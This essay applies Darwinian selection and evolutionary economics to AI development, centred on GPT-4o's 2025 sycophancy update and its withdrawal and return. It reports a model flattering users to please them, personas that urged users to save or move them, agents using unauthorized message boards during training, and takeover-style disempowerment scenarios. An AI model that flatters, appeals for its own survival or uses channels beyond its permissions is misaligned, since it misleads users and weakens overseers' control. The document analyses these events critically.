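In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin considered unconscious selection more important for his argument than methodical selection, in which breeders set out to make a new strain. A man who keeps pointers, for example, gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own. He does not intend to change the breed, but Darwin was sure that centuries of such choices would change it. Similarly, gardeners in classical times grew the best pears they could find without imagining the fruit people would eat in Darwin's day.

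In those cases the result was unplanned but welcome. Two other breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep descended from the same stock. Neither bred in outside sheep for more than fifty years, yet the flocks came to look like two different varieties. Darwin thought the owners could not have expected this or even wished for it. He attributed the difference to their choices of which sheep to breed, though some of it may have been chance, since two small, closed flocks will grow different even if their owners choose at random.

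Selection can also change a trait that breeders don't look at, if it tends to accompany one they want. Darwin called this the correlation of growth. He reported that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so a breeder who selects for short beaks will probably get small feet too.

Developers can select for traits they did not intend. The first term of the Price equation depends on the covariance between a trait and the number of successors, which is the same whether or not anyone pays attention to the trait. Suppose that four models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for usefulness, and that developers build 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors from them based only on those scores. If the same models score 1, 1, 3 and 3 for flattery, the covariance between flattery and number of successors is 0.5. With perfect inheritance, average flattery rises from 2 to 2.5, although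 developers did not intend it. If the flattery scores are instead 3, 1, 1 and 3, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 2.

Unintended change depends on which traits happen to go together, and we can't learn that from the theory of selection. Darwin expected selection to change mainly the traits that people cared about. Varieties of cabbage differ greatly in their leaves, which people eat, and hardly at all in their flowers.

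### The Russian foxes

The most famous evidence that selecting for one trait can also produce others comes from an experiment that the Soviet scientist Dmitri Belyaev began in the 1950s. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. He put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear. According to *Human Social Evolution*, about the tamest tenth of each generation became parents.

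In the usual account, Belyaev bred foxes for tameness and within ten generations had foxes that craved human attention. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur, as many dogs do. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev concluded that selection for tameness had altered several connected systems in the body. If he was right, a breeder who selects only for calmness will predictably change how the animals look as well.

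Lord and colleagues found that many of these traits predated the experiment. The foxes descended from animals on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the late nineteenth century and had deliberately selected for white markings. Some of the farmers' foxes had floppy ears, and many were unusually friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter, holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia.

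"The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome" proposes three criteria for deciding whether selection for tameness caused a trait. The trait must appear, or quickly become more common, when the selection begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. Within the selected population, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. No trait from the fox experiment met all three criteria. White markings occurred in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 percent and 1 percent, but nobody had shown that tamer foxes were more likely to have either trait. Ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both populations, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent.

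The difference in white markings could be due to chance, because both populations were small. Or Belyaev may have favored foxes with these traits without realizing it, since he was looking for the traits and could see them while he judged a fox's behavior. In that case the white fur would be a product of unconscious selection rather than a side effect of tameness.

Other biologists have defended the original reading. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, disputed the criticism but conceded that a few of the farm foxes were already fairly calm, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but call the three criteria too restrictive. According to *The domestication of the larynx*,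 selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also produced changes that nobody had selected for. By contrast, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between the skulls of farmed and wild foxes than between those of tame and untame farmed foxes. That study had few skulls, but it suggests that much of the change came before Belyaev's experiment.

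Fox farmers on Prince Edward Island found better evidence of an unwanted side effect. When they crossed two foxes with white markings, some of the offspring held their heads tilted. Belyaev later saw the same thing in his foxes, so the white markings and the tilted head may share a genetic cause.

Breeding for one trait can change correlated traits, but a new trait that appears during selection isn't necessarily a side effect of it. Similarly, an unwanted trait that people notice in an AI after a change in training may have been there before, or may have come from another change the developer made at the same time.

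### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial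 on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A change that raises their share to 30 percent leaves it ahead by 0.71 to 0.69, so a developer who tested two such changes separately would see the candid answer win both times. Together, the two changes raise the share to 40 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

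The users who rated the answers were in much the same position as Darwin's owner of pointers. Each was judging one answer, and probably few meant to change the model's character for everyone else. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

#### What the tests missed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its standard evaluations, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published model guidelines discouraged it.

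Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and they released the update because users in the test had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking them.

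#### How much each side can claim

The episode counts against any version of the design objection that assumes developers get what they intend. OpenAI had written that it didn't want sycophancy, but its own training and testing selected for it. People rewarded the AI for telling them what they wanted to hear, as Hendrycks had predicted.

It is much weaker support for his larger conclusion. The change came from one round of training, not the gradual buildup over generations that Boudry and Friederich say a Darwinian explanation needs. A model that flatters people also needn't resist being switched off. Harris's result that deception spreads when it is rewarded with computing power assumes that the reward continues, whereas OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as a breeder would remove an animal with an unwanted trait.

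OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the old version and because flattery is easy to notice, unlike, say, a slight bias in financial advice. The reversal was only partial. The spiral personas, most of which came from GPT-4o, became common before this update and subsided only in August. Whatever encouraged them seems to have been present in versions of the model that OpenAI considered acceptable.

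OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also provisional. The sycophancy clearly became worse with the update, but the company had already worried about it in GPT-4o. Neither post reports a comparison between two versions that differed only in the thumbs-up signal, and the fox experiment lacked this kind of evidence too. The company wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, which outsiders cannot check.

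A possible case from 2026 is even less certain. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorized message boards during training before the attack on Hugging Face. If sharing information helped agents complete more tasks, and training rewarded completion, training may have favored a habit OpenAI did not want. But the outside investigators did not test this, and the agents may instead have recognized that messages would be useful.

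Skeptics can fairly ask how often developers select for traits they did not intend. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* examines examples that Shah and colleagues collected of models pursuing an unintended goal despite correct feedback. One model had learned to ask for the values of unknowns before evaluating an algebraic expression, and it asked a pointless question even when the expression had no unknowns. Shah and colleagues built many of the examples to demonstrate the problem, and they warned that such examples show little about how likely it is in practice.

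OpenAI did not build the sycophantic update as a demonstration. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, the update had a simpler cause: some of the feedback favored agreeable answers. A developer can fix that by changing the feedback. It is harder to know what to change when the feedback is correct but the model learns the wrong thing from it.

### Judging by outward behavior

OpenAI's testers could notice the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Müller and colleagues are more concerned about rare failures, and they expect that people will have to judge evolvable AI by its behavior alone.

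Boudry accepts that this is probably true and "not without risk," but replies that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by their looks and behavior, without knowing anything about genes or embryos. Even now, some plant breeders bombard seeds with radiation and keep whichever mutants they like. Boudry and Friederich say that if AI systems become impenetrable, engineers will be returning to an earlier, more primitive kind of engineering.

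They acknowledge that this kind of breeding sometimes went badly wrong. Potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Their answer therefore shows that people can domesticate something they don't understand, but not that they can do so safely.

Overlooking a rare fault is more serious in AI than in animal breeding because of scale. A breeder who misses one produces a few bad animals, but a company runs the same model for everyone, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy will usually trigger it in the others. If 500 million people each used a model once a week and it failed disastrously once in a million uses, there would be about 500 disasters a week. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, the company would have to run about three million realistic tests without a failure.

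Training also differs from breeding in how much it changes. Darwin observed that breeders can hardly select for anything they can't see, and that domestic breeds consequently differ much less in their internal organs than in their appearance. A new breed of dog still has a heart and liver much like those that natural selection had tested for millions of years. Training shapes the whole of a language model, including the parts that developers can't interpret, and no long period of natural selection has tested those parts.

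Developers have some advantages over breeders. They can return a model to the same state and test it again, which breeders cannot do with an animal. They can also search the weights for signs of what a model is computing, and Boudry and Friederich cite early progress on this. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack read the agents' private reasoning. But reasoning is also output, and training can alter it without altering what the model then does. Müller and colleagues claim that evaluation will "inevitably" be limited to behavior, but this is a forecast about research that may turn out better than they expect.

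Even if they are right, missing a fault is different from selecting for it. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will survive testing, but it won't become more common unless it helps the system pass the tests or accompanies something that does. Unlike most rare faults, deceiving the testers would meet that condition. So the argument from outward behavior gives strong reason to expect accidents, but much weaker reason to expect AI to become steadily more selfish.

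### Aviation, nuclear power and the market

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to erode safety because careful companies lose to careless ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer.

The main example is aviation. Passengers care about safety, so airlines investigate every accident and advertise their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulation and a better understanding of physics and engineering also made flying safer.

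The other example is nuclear power. Critics once predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would cut corners. Instead, nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting the major accidents. The critics also expected civilian reactors to help more countries get nuclear weapons. That happened in some early cases, but governments have also offered help with civilian reactors to persuade other countries not to build weapons.

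The two examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, and Boudry and Friederich claim no more than that. They add the condition that consumers, regulators and courts must reward safety. But that condition explains most of the safety in their examples, especially in the nuclear case, so reactor safety is better evidence for regulation than for competition. Nuclear regulators have been so strict that some analysts, as Boudry and Friederich report, think the rules have held the industry back.

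#### Breadth of use

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has more uses than these technologies. Nuclear engineers can concentrate on a few well-understood dangers, such as a loss of coolant that melts the reactor's core, and inspectors can watch uranium enrichment plants to stop the spread of weapons. AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and regulators may not anticipate them all.

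One reply is that wide use will also bring wide scrutiny. Many testers, customers and regulators will each select for something different, and none of them will select for selfishness. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this, since two days of general use revealed the sycophancy that earlier testing had missed. But OpenAI had run many tests before the release, and none of them measured sycophancy. More selection pressures help only if at least one of them opposes the harmful trait, and in this case the pressure from users favored it.

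#### Opacity

They also concede that engineers understand how reactors and airplanes work much better than they understand language models. They repeat that breeders managed without such understanding, and that selecting something you don't understand is not blind selection.

That is correct about selfishness, but it is a weak defense of the comparison with nuclear power, because engineers made reactors safe largely by understanding them. They list the ways a reactor could fail and trace each one to combinations of smaller failures. Suppose a meltdown requires two cooling pumps to fail in the same emergency, and each pump fails in one emergency out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in one emergency out of a million.

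A company could similarly use one copy of a model to check another. But the copies share the same weights, so whatever misleads the first will often mislead the second, and the combined failure rate might stay close to one in a thousand. Reactors can have this problem too, for example if both pumps are in a basement that floods. But engineers can see that the pumps are in the same basement, while nobody can yet say with confidence which weaknesses two language models share.

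The two differences, breadth and opacity, also make each other harder to deal with. If engineers poorly understand a single-use machine, they can compensate by testing it thoroughly in that use. If they understood a general-purpose machine well, they could predict how it would behave in situations they had not tested. Developers of general-purpose AI can't fully rely on either method. Boudry and Friederich discuss breadth and opacity separately, so they don't consider how the two interact.

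#### Harm that customers don't notice

A further difference, which they don't discuss, is that a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, so passengers' choices push airlines toward safety. People who receive flattering advice may enjoy it, and any harm may come months later or fall on somebody else.

The history of cigarettes may be a better guide to traits like that. Tobacco companies competed fiercely for decades, but customers' preferences did little to make smoking safe, because the pleasure was immediate and the illness took years to appear. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up, so a company that waits for the results will release updates later than a competitor that doesn't.

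## The objection that selection language hides who is responsible

A company that skips a slow test because its competitors skip it has still made a decision. A historian who later writes that "selection favored" the company's model leaves out that decision, the users who rewarded the model, and the officials who allowed its sale.

Critics also object when people describe genes, memes or chatbots as schemers that plot to get themselves copied, but that is a separate objection. "Flattery spread because flattering models kept more users" contains no schemer, yet it leaves out the people who chose to build or release those models. "The persona tricked its users into saving it" presents the persona as a schemer and mentions the users only as its victims.

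### Alchian on firms that nobody steered

Economists argued in the early 1950s about explanations of business firms that leave out the decision-makers. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to explain markets without assuming that owners know how to earn the highest possible profit. He thought they couldn't know, because every plan has a range of possible results. One plan might earn more on average but carry a greater risk of ruin, and the goal of maximizing profit doesn't settle which plan to choose. In Alchian's account, firms stay in business if they make some profit and disappear if they lose money, whatever their owners intended.

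Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing the travelers' reasons. If the gas stations are moved to another road, the traffic will move too, although no traveler has changed course.

His wage example is more realistic. Suppose wages rise by 25 percent and every owner truthfully tells a researcher that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. A firm's total costs rise by 20 percent if wages make up 80 percent of them, but by only 10 percent if wages make up 40 percent. (The percentages are invented, but the argument is Alchian's.) Firms that rely heavily on labor will close more often, so the average surviving firm will use less labor per machine than the average firm did before. A survey of owners' intentions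 would not reveal the cause of this change, because no owner intended it.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill, using a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the loser of the first toss catches up. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. Asking the players still ahead about their methods would teach an interviewer nothing. Likewise, the head of an AI company that has outlasted its rivals may deserve less credit, or less blame, than a history centered on that person suggests.

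Alchian allowed for purposeful action, writing that motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary to produce such outcomes. He expected owners to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, and sometimes to innovate by accident when they copied badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

### Penrose's reply

In 1952, the economist Edith Penrose criticized three biological analogies, including the one in Alchian's article. In *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics “A Bad Thing”?*, Levallois (2011) places her criticism in the context of postwar American politics.

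Penrose accepted that a comparison with nature can brighten a dull analysis, but she thought it can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. In her view, firms and organisms have too little in common. People who run firms deliberately seek profit, and she argued that economists should give up any biological analogy that cannot include that motive.

She also worried about its effect on readers. In a passage that Levallois quotes, she wrote that such analogies divert attention from ethics and public policy and surround the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability." Her example was the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest." Rockefeller compared it to a splendid rose that people can produce only by sacrificing the buds around it, and he saw this as a law of nature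 and of God. His comparison supports Penrose's point better than his own, because it depends on a gardener who cuts off the other buds.

Alchian said plainly that he wasn't denying human purpose, so Penrose's complaint about motives only partly applies to him. It is a stronger objection to his taking the conditions firms face as given. Somebody decided where to put the gas stations outside Chicago. Wages may rise because a union won a strike or a legislature passed a law. Alchian could explain which firms survive under certain conditions, but much of the politics is in how those conditions came about.

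Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics. She told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion, and he reported that she did not take human deliberation for granted. Her earlier and later views are compatible, because people's decisions can cause an outcome even if something else caused them to want what they wanted or to be the ones deciding.

The same gap appears in claims about AI. Hendrycks expects companies that check their agents less to outcompete companies that check them more. If that happens, the careful companies will suffer real losses, even if nobody planned them. But the size of the advantage will depend on who pays when an unchecked agent does harm, which legislators and courts strongly influence.

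### Describing genes and models as schemers

One example in the complaint about schemers is the cocker spaniel, whose genes supposedly trick breeders with irresistible puppies. Boudry and Friederich trace this way of talking to biologists who ask what evolution is "for" and look for something that lasts long enough to benefit. Individual animals die within a generation, but copies of a stretch of DNA can persist for a very long time, so biologists treat the DNA as if it were pursuing its own survival.

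Selfishness in this sense has little to do with character. Selfish genes can produce unselfish animals, and a spaniel's genes are as selfish as a wolf's, so we can't infer from selfish genes whether a dog bites. Similarly, someone could describe even a simple chess program as cunningly manipulating people into copying it, without learning anything about how the program behaves.

Boudry and Friederich think talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no agent with intentions is doing the selecting. It can help explain a superstition that people pick up from each other without much thought, but it helps much less with a legal code that people deliberately revise, because their reasons explain the changes better.

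Biologists sometimes treat an organism as an agent with a goal, and they sometimes treat natural selection itself as an agent that chooses. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates these easily confused habits in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He defends treating organisms as agents, provided that an organism's traits work together toward a single overall goal, as a bear's fur, fat and winter sleep all help it survive the cold. He is much more doubtful about describing selection as a chooser.

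By this standard, a language model is a poor candidate. Its politeness may come from users' ratings, its programming skill from automatic tests and its refusals from a safety team. These traits needn't serve any common goal, let alone that of being copied. Okasha's doubts about selection as a chooser also show how the two complaints can overlap, since writing that selection "wanted" a flattering model replaces the real choosers with an imaginary one.

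Godfrey-Smith made a related point in his 2009 book on Darwinian populations. People are very good at following plots and rivalries, and stories about genes with agendas draw on that skill, so these stories can feel more explanatory than they are.

#### Does a deployed model have a stake in its own spread?

In his 2026 reply to Müller and colleagues, Boudry argues that a language model lacks even the kind of interest that a gene has. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know that they deceive, but the genes for the markings are common today because they helped earlier moths survive. Boudry thinks this feedback between effect and copying makes it reasonable to speak of a gene's interests. He finds no such feedback in a deployed language model, because "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone." He concludes that a chatbot that misleads a user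 only appears to deceive, just as one that declares its love only appears to be in love.

Boudry is right about a single copy of a chatbot, which normally has no successor. His claim is too strong for the model as a product, because users' reactions affect how long a company sells it and how the company trains the next one. This feedback loop has run for only a few model generations, whereas a moth's markings evolved over a great many. A few generations can preserve an existing trait, but they can hardly have produced an elaborate survival strategy.

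There is also a practical argument for describing AI systems in mental terms. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, points out that people inside the leading AI companies routinely talk about a model's motivations because doing so helps them predict what it will do. Boudry replies that the word "goal" covers both the drives of living things, which persist in every situation and include a deep impulse to stay alive, and programmed goals, which are narrow and depend on the task. A reader of his essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, that this period is growing quickly, and that agents with lasting goals will probably follow soon.

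Boudry and his critics can both be partly right. An agent that finds a way around a broken tool to finish a task is pursuing a goal in a useful sense. But it would take separate evidence to show that the agent wants to be copied, and more again to show that earlier agents left more successors because they wanted to be copied.

#### Sydney without a plot

We can explain how a persona spreads without treating it as a schemer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does this for Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney on social media, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney-like behavior in models from other companies, and companies usually adjust their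 products to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney spread partly because it is easy for machines to represent and reproduce. In their account, a user, a reporter or a developer acts at every step, and no step requires Sydney to have wanted anything. The account could still be wrong about inheritance, because models might behave this way just as easily if they had learned about moody, resentful machines from science fiction.

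### Pressures that outlast the people

Naming the people involved can also hide a cause. A newspaper might report that an executive replaced his staff with AI, when any other executive in that job would have done the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument about whole societies.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. Like Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues expect careful businesses to lose ground to careless ones, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. No AI system has to plan any of this. They write that people who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

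Boudry and Friederich agree that competition between companies can lead to results that no company intended, but they doubt that selfish AI will be one of them.

How much individuals matter depends partly on how quickly resistance fails. Suppose that careful companies hold half of a market and stay the same size, while the rest grow by 5 percent a year. After twenty years, the careful companies will still hold about 27 percent of the market. A company that holds out that long may give a legislature time to act.

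Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legislatures would reliably fix the problem, because the people who could change the incentives are under pressure too. Companies can spend their growing profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government could tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens, but it would then depend less on its citizens for revenue. Governments that rely on oil revenue are already in this position, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

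#### Jedlička on resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that could slow it down. For example, workers who lose their jobs can organize. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI and demanded protective rules. He also expects governments to follow different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He therefore finds it misleading to describe one worldwide slide into powerlessness.

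He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door. Somebody has to open it, and somebody has to decide to go through. Penrose made much the same complaint about analogies that made the growth of firms look inevitable.

The historical examples show that people resist, but Jedlička's case also depends on whether resistance works, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also have a reason to expect weaker resistance in the future, since a government with advanced AI might detect and suppress a protest before it grew. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment they describe. His argument makes that outcome less certain but doesn't show that it is unlikely.

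The disagreement is largely about who can escape selection pressure. If a legislature is able and free to remove the advantage that careless companies have, its choice explains a great deal. But if companies have already captured the legislature, replacing a few of its members will make little difference.

### Replace the person, then the incentive

A thought experiment can help decide whether to explain an outcome by a person's choices or by a selection pressure. In the first case, someone else who might realistically have been appointed holds the job, and everything else stays the same. In the second, the original person holds the job, but it rewards different things. The explanation should give most weight to whichever change affects the outcome more.

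The following invented figures show how often a company might release a flattering update under each assumption.

| Situation | As it happened | Different manager, same incentive | Same manager, different incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incentive matters most | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| The manager matters most | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Flattery needs both causes | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Either cause is enough | 80% | 78% | 77% |

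If flattery needs both causes, it is pointless to argue about which is the real one. The last row could describe a company whose manager likes flattering answers and whose bonuses also reward them. Either cause would be enough, so the outcome changes only when both do. The row is easy to misread as showing that neither the manager nor the incentive matters.

In Alchian's examples, the incentive explains more than the individuals do. Replacing the travelers would not change the outcome, but moving the gasoline would. When a hobbyist breeds spaniels for herself, her own preference matters more, and the ears will change if a breeder who prefers pointed ears takes over the kennel. But a breeder who sells puppies may have to supply floppy ears whatever she prefers, and then the buyers' taste explains more than hers does.

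The experiment also partly answers Kronfeldner's criticism that calling an idea "fit" merely restates what people wanted. If people with quite different wants would have ended up with the same result, their wants can't be the whole explanation.

One difficulty is that people create incentives too. If a manager releases flattering models because her bonus depends on weekly use, somebody designed that bonus. The same two replacements, of the people and of their incentives, can then be tried on the board of directors, then on the investors and the legislature. Another difficulty is that, because nobody can rerun history, researchers would have to compare companies that changed their leaders but kept their incentives with companies that did the reverse. These companies would probably differ in other ways as well.

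### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days after users protested, and later retired it. One explanation for its return is that many users had become attached to the model and complained when it disappeared, and OpenAI wanted to keep those users. This is plainer than saying, as someone who likes memetic explanations might, that the persona secured its survival by making people love it.

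The model's return is unusually close to a test of the incentive. Presumably much the same managers withdrew the model and restored it days later. The main change was the protest, which gave them a stronger incentive to restore it. This suggests that pressure from users explains the return better than the managers' personalities do. The comparison isn't perfect, because the managers had also learned how attached users were. They may have cared about that attachment all along but underestimated it.

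The managers' importance is harder to judge because there was no comparable replacement of them. Different managers might have kept GPT-4o available for a while instead of withdrawing it abruptly, which would have left users little to protest about. Managers' choices can explain how the model was withdrawn even if pressure from users explains why the withdrawal was reversed.

The model's later retirement shows that users' attachment was not enough to keep it available. By then, fewer users may have been attached to it, the model may have become too expensive to run, or OpenAI may have grown more worried about its effects. Each of these would change the incentive to keep the model in a different way, and without knowing which of them mattered, we can't say whether other managers would have kept it.

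#### What "the persona secured its survival" adds

The claim about the persona adds something to the plainer account only if the chatbot's messages helped cause the protest. They could have, since some spiral personas wrote manifestos and suggested that users move them to other companies' models. Researchers could test this by comparing users whose chats contained appeals to save the model with equally devoted users whose chats did not. If the first group protested more, the appeals probably made a difference.

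Even that result would not show that the appeals had evolved for the purpose. Showing this would require evidence that earlier personas had spread by making such appeals, and a single withdrawal and return isn't enough. The episode could begin such a history if OpenAI or its competitors gave later models the same warmth because they remembered the protest.

"Survival" is also a misleading word here. OpenAI must have kept GPT-4o's weights while the model was unavailable, or it could not have restored it so quickly. Users lost and regained access to the model. The idea of a persona skilled at survival is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later decision to retire the model. An account that names the users and the company can explain the withdrawal, the restoration and the retirement through the same actors.

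The episode counts somewhat against Boudry's claim that a deployed model has no stake in its own spread, because users' feelings about GPT-4o affected whether they could keep using it. But the stake in the ordinary sense belonged to people, since users stood to lose a companion and OpenAI stood to lose paying customers.

### Causes and blame

None of this settles who deserves blame. Suppose a prison guard takes a bribe that any of his colleagues would have taken. Replacing him would not have prevented the bribe, but higher pay might have. Low pay is therefore the better explanation of why bribery is common in that prison, but the guard is still guilty of taking the money.

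Pressure can reduce blame, depending on the consequences of refusing. A company that would have gone bankrupt if it had delayed a release has a better excuse than one that would have lost 1 percent of its revenue, although even bankruptcy would not excuse every kind of harm. Replacing the manager in the thought experiment doesn't show how serious those consequences would have been, because two managers might both give in, one because she had no real alternative and the other because he didn't care.

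Legal responsibility depends on still other questions. A court may order a dog's owner to pay for a bite even if generations of breeders made the dog aggressive. Likewise, it can judge whether a company tested its chatbot properly without deciding whether chatbots satisfy Lewontin's conditions. The company might argue that competition left it no choice, but the court could examine that claim about its circumstances like any other.

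A careful selection explanation can add to the list of people responsible. Anyone giving one should say who kept some variants and dropped others, by what standard, and who could have changed that standard. For a flattering chatbot, these people might include the managers who released it, the directors who tied bonuses to weekly use and the legislators who chose not to regulate it. Users belong on the list too, but each user's share of the blame is small because one click on a thumbs-up button has almost no effect on the model. The company decides to add up millions of these clicks and train on the total, and only the company can see that total.

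The choice of words can also affect what people do next. Jedlička notes that the political reaction to layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom or what the public holds responsible. If people hear that selection made an outcome inevitable, they may not try to prevent it, which is what Penrose feared. But if they blame a single executive, they may be satisfied when he resigns, even though his successor will face the same competitors and bonus scheme.
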